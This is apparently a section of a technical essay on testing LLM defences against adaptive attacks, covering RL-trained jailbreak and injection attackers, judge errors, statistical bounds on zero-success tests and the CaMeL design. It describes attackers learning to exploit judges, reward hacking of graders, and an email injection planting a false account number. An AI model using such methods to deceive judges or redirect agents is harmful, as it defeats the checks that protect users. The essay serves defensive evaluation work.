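An adaptive test can still miss a defence's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published classifier defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. They found that simpler attacks aimed at the defence's most important parts usually worked better. They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, so an RL-trained attacker still needs a person to study the defence and choose the attacker's actions and reward.

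They also found that many attacks had optimised the wrong quantity. A higher loss didn't mean a better attack, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. The reward has the same role in RL, so before training, the tester can score a few known successes and failures to check whether the successes get higher rewards.

Training may also stop too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. Shah and colleagues gave every injection attacker the same budget, based on when rewards levelled off against undefended models, but a defended model may well take longer to break.

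Their results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that this happened. Four fixed attack templates succeeded against the activation-trained version 39.3% of the time on average, over 208 examples. The trained attacker's two sets of examples also add up to 208, and the best of its eight suffixes worked on about 35% of them. Trying all four templates on every example would break at least 39.3%, so unless the runs differed in some other way, the trained attacker was weaker than the four templates together. Output training looked worse than activation training on this model only under adaptive attack, so an undertrained attacker may partly explain the reversed ranking.

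To catch such cases, Carlini and colleagues recommend running several attacks on each example and counting the defence as broken on that example if any of them succeeds. They also recommend random search as a check on more sophisticated methods. An untrained attacker provides the same kind of check on an RL-trained one. Hand-written injections already succeeded against Shah and colleagues' targets 82% to 88% of the time, and their paper gives no results for the attacker before training, so it is unclear how much RL added.

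An attacker can also be weak because it lacks variety. If all eight of its suffixes use the same trick, they test the system little more than one would. A tester can group the attempts by strategy, reward new strategies, and train several attackers from different random seeds. People should also attack the system, since a large group of them beat automated search in the October 2025 competition.

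### When the defence has seen the attacks

A defence may have learned to resist little beyond the attacks used to test it. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attacks it was trained on, even if they are the strongest known, because it has adapted to them.

Shah and colleagues' jailbreak test comes close to this problem. They trained both defences on prompts from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. The RL attacker also began with PAIR-style examples, but for different requests. It could move away from that style during training, but it made only about 1,800 attempts. Some of the very low success rates against activation training, including 0% on two models, may therefore show resistance only to familiar attacks. A tester could check this by starting another attacker from a different kind of example, or by training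 it on an undefended model first.

### A judge that the attacker learns to deceive

In the injection test, a program checked how the reply began, which left the attacker little to exploit. The jailbreak test used StrongReject, a language model that scores how far a reply complies with a harmful request. StrongReject supplied both the reward and the final result, so any error the attacker learned to exploit would count as a success. Beutel and colleagues had a similar problem with the attacker they rewarded only for success, because the same moderation system trained and graded it.

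*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways, kept the replies that StrongReject flagged as harmful, and had people rate them. Many of the flagged replies were harmless. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, so the judges' accuracy on all replies would be higher. But errors on flagged replies matter most because a success rate counts only those replies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

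False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the share of reported successes that are real as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that really succeed, $\eta$ the probability that the judge flags a real success, and $\phi$ the probability that it flags a failure. The paper puts simple text-matching scorers at about $\eta = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.3$. If 1% of attempts really succeed, only 3% of the reported successes are real. Even with $\phi = 0.01$, about half are false. The researchers had noticed the problem when their own software reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

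RL makes this worse because the attacker earns a reward for every false alarm and learns to produce more of them, so $\phi$ doesn't stay fixed. Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker that got high scores for repetitive text that revealed nothing about the defence. Wallace and colleagues blocked a related shortcut in GPT-Red's jailbreak training by rejecting prompts that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the target to translate or rephrase it.

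The tester can look for such shortcuts before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses two factors to predict which of a judge's errors a model will exploit: how often the judge accepts a faulty pattern and how readily the model produces it. In 5 of 12 main training runs, the pattern the model ended up exploiting was not the highest on either factor. These models were solving maths problems, so the method still needs to be tested on attackers.

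A judge also needs checking on new examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Using a second judge for the final score removes some errors, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often agree on the wrong answer. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. For a serious claim, people should read those replies and some that the judge passed as harmless, since a judge can also miss successful attacks.

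### What no successes can show

Suppose a trained attacker, no longer learning, makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%. For $n$ attempts,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

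With 1,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.997^{500}$). Even at 0.05%, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

An owner who wants 95% confidence that an attacker making 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success needs about 29,000 test attempts without a success. For the same confidence and risk limit, the test needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker would make.

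Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much a model's chance of passing a test without a failure depends on its failure rate. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent prompts, while one that fails on 0.1% has a 59% chance. A result with no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

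These calculations need independent attempts, and prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. For groups of $m$ prompts with correlation $\rho$, an approximate effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 294 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this as a rule of thumb and recommends modeling the correlation for the final report.

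The attacker's chance of success also depends on how they spread attempts across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the success rate as varying between requests according to a Beta distribution. If that distribution is Beta(1, 332), with an average of 0.3%, an attacker who picks a new request at random for each of 500 attempts succeeds at least once 78% of the time. An attacker who makes all 500 attempts on a single random request succeeds about 60% of the time, because some requests are much harder than others.

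### Why a learning attacker is different

An attacker's success rate changes during training, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel. If a tester had stopped that attack after 1,000 early failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, the bound would not have accounted for what the attacker was about to learn.

Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains, because each attempt depends on earlier ones. Another trial requires starting again with a new seed or operator and no information shared between the campaigns.

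Shah and colleagues' jailbreak test on the activation-trained Qwen3-8B shows how much the unit matters. The attacker made 40 attempts on each of 85 held-out requests, and none succeeded. The same result gives three very different upper bounds:

| Unit counted as a trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 3,400 | 0.09% |
| Harmful request | 85 | 3.5% |
| Trained attacker | 1 | 95% |

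The 0.09% bound isn't justified because the attempts weren't independent; the attacker often saw its earlier failures on the same request. The 3.5% bound is reasonable for this attacker on similar requests. With this method, the tester can learn almost nothing from one training run about whether another would produce a successful attacker. To bring the upper bound on that probability below 5%, the tester would need 59 independent runs without a success.

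Few owners could afford 59 runs, but one failed campaign can still be good evidence if the tester knows how reliable the procedure is. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign breaks a system with a serious weakness, and $q_0$ the probability that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

With Kaur's illustrative values of $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, the factor is 1/9, so an owner who began at 50% should put the probability of a serious weakness at 10%. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of acceptably safe systems, the probability falls only to 40%.

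Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, a system the tester knows to be weak. A defended model with a known but well-hidden flaw would be a better choice than an undefended model that simple templates already break, because it would show more about whether the attacker can find difficult weaknesses.

Reports should state the unit for ordinary tests as well. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, so readers can't use the published numbers to calculate the share of harmful replies, which matters more to users.

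### When a design can replace part of the test

A system's design can sometimes prove that an attack is impossible, which no number of failed attacks can do. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks when proofs are available. For image classifiers, these proofs usually show only that no small change to particular images can fool the model. A restriction on what an agent can do may rule out attacks through any possible input, but only attacks with certain goals.

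*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, the design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, as a version of the Dual LLM pattern. One language model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls, while another reads untrusted content but can't use tools. The plan is a program in restricted Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels data by source and enforces security policies when the program runs.

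Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice and pay it. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A hidden instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that reads the email can't add one. For the attacker's goal of forwarding the inbox, as for the email agent that cannot send, testers can use a software check instead of the adaptive attack.

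The email can still contain a false account number. The program would pass it to the payment tool, and only a policy could stop the payment, for example by requiring the user to confirm any account number taken from an email. If the policy is missing or the user confirms without looking, the attack succeeds without changing the plan. Such a design also doesn't stop a false statement in an email from appearing in a summary.

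The guarantee also depends on the software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that Python's flexible types, exceptions and ability to inspect its own code make programs hard to analyse, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. It proposes a simpler language built for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to another in systems with several agents.

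CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, with a fairly small loss in completed tasks. An owner who adopts such a design can have engineers check the interpreter and policies, and use an RL-trained attacker to look for false values that the policies let through.
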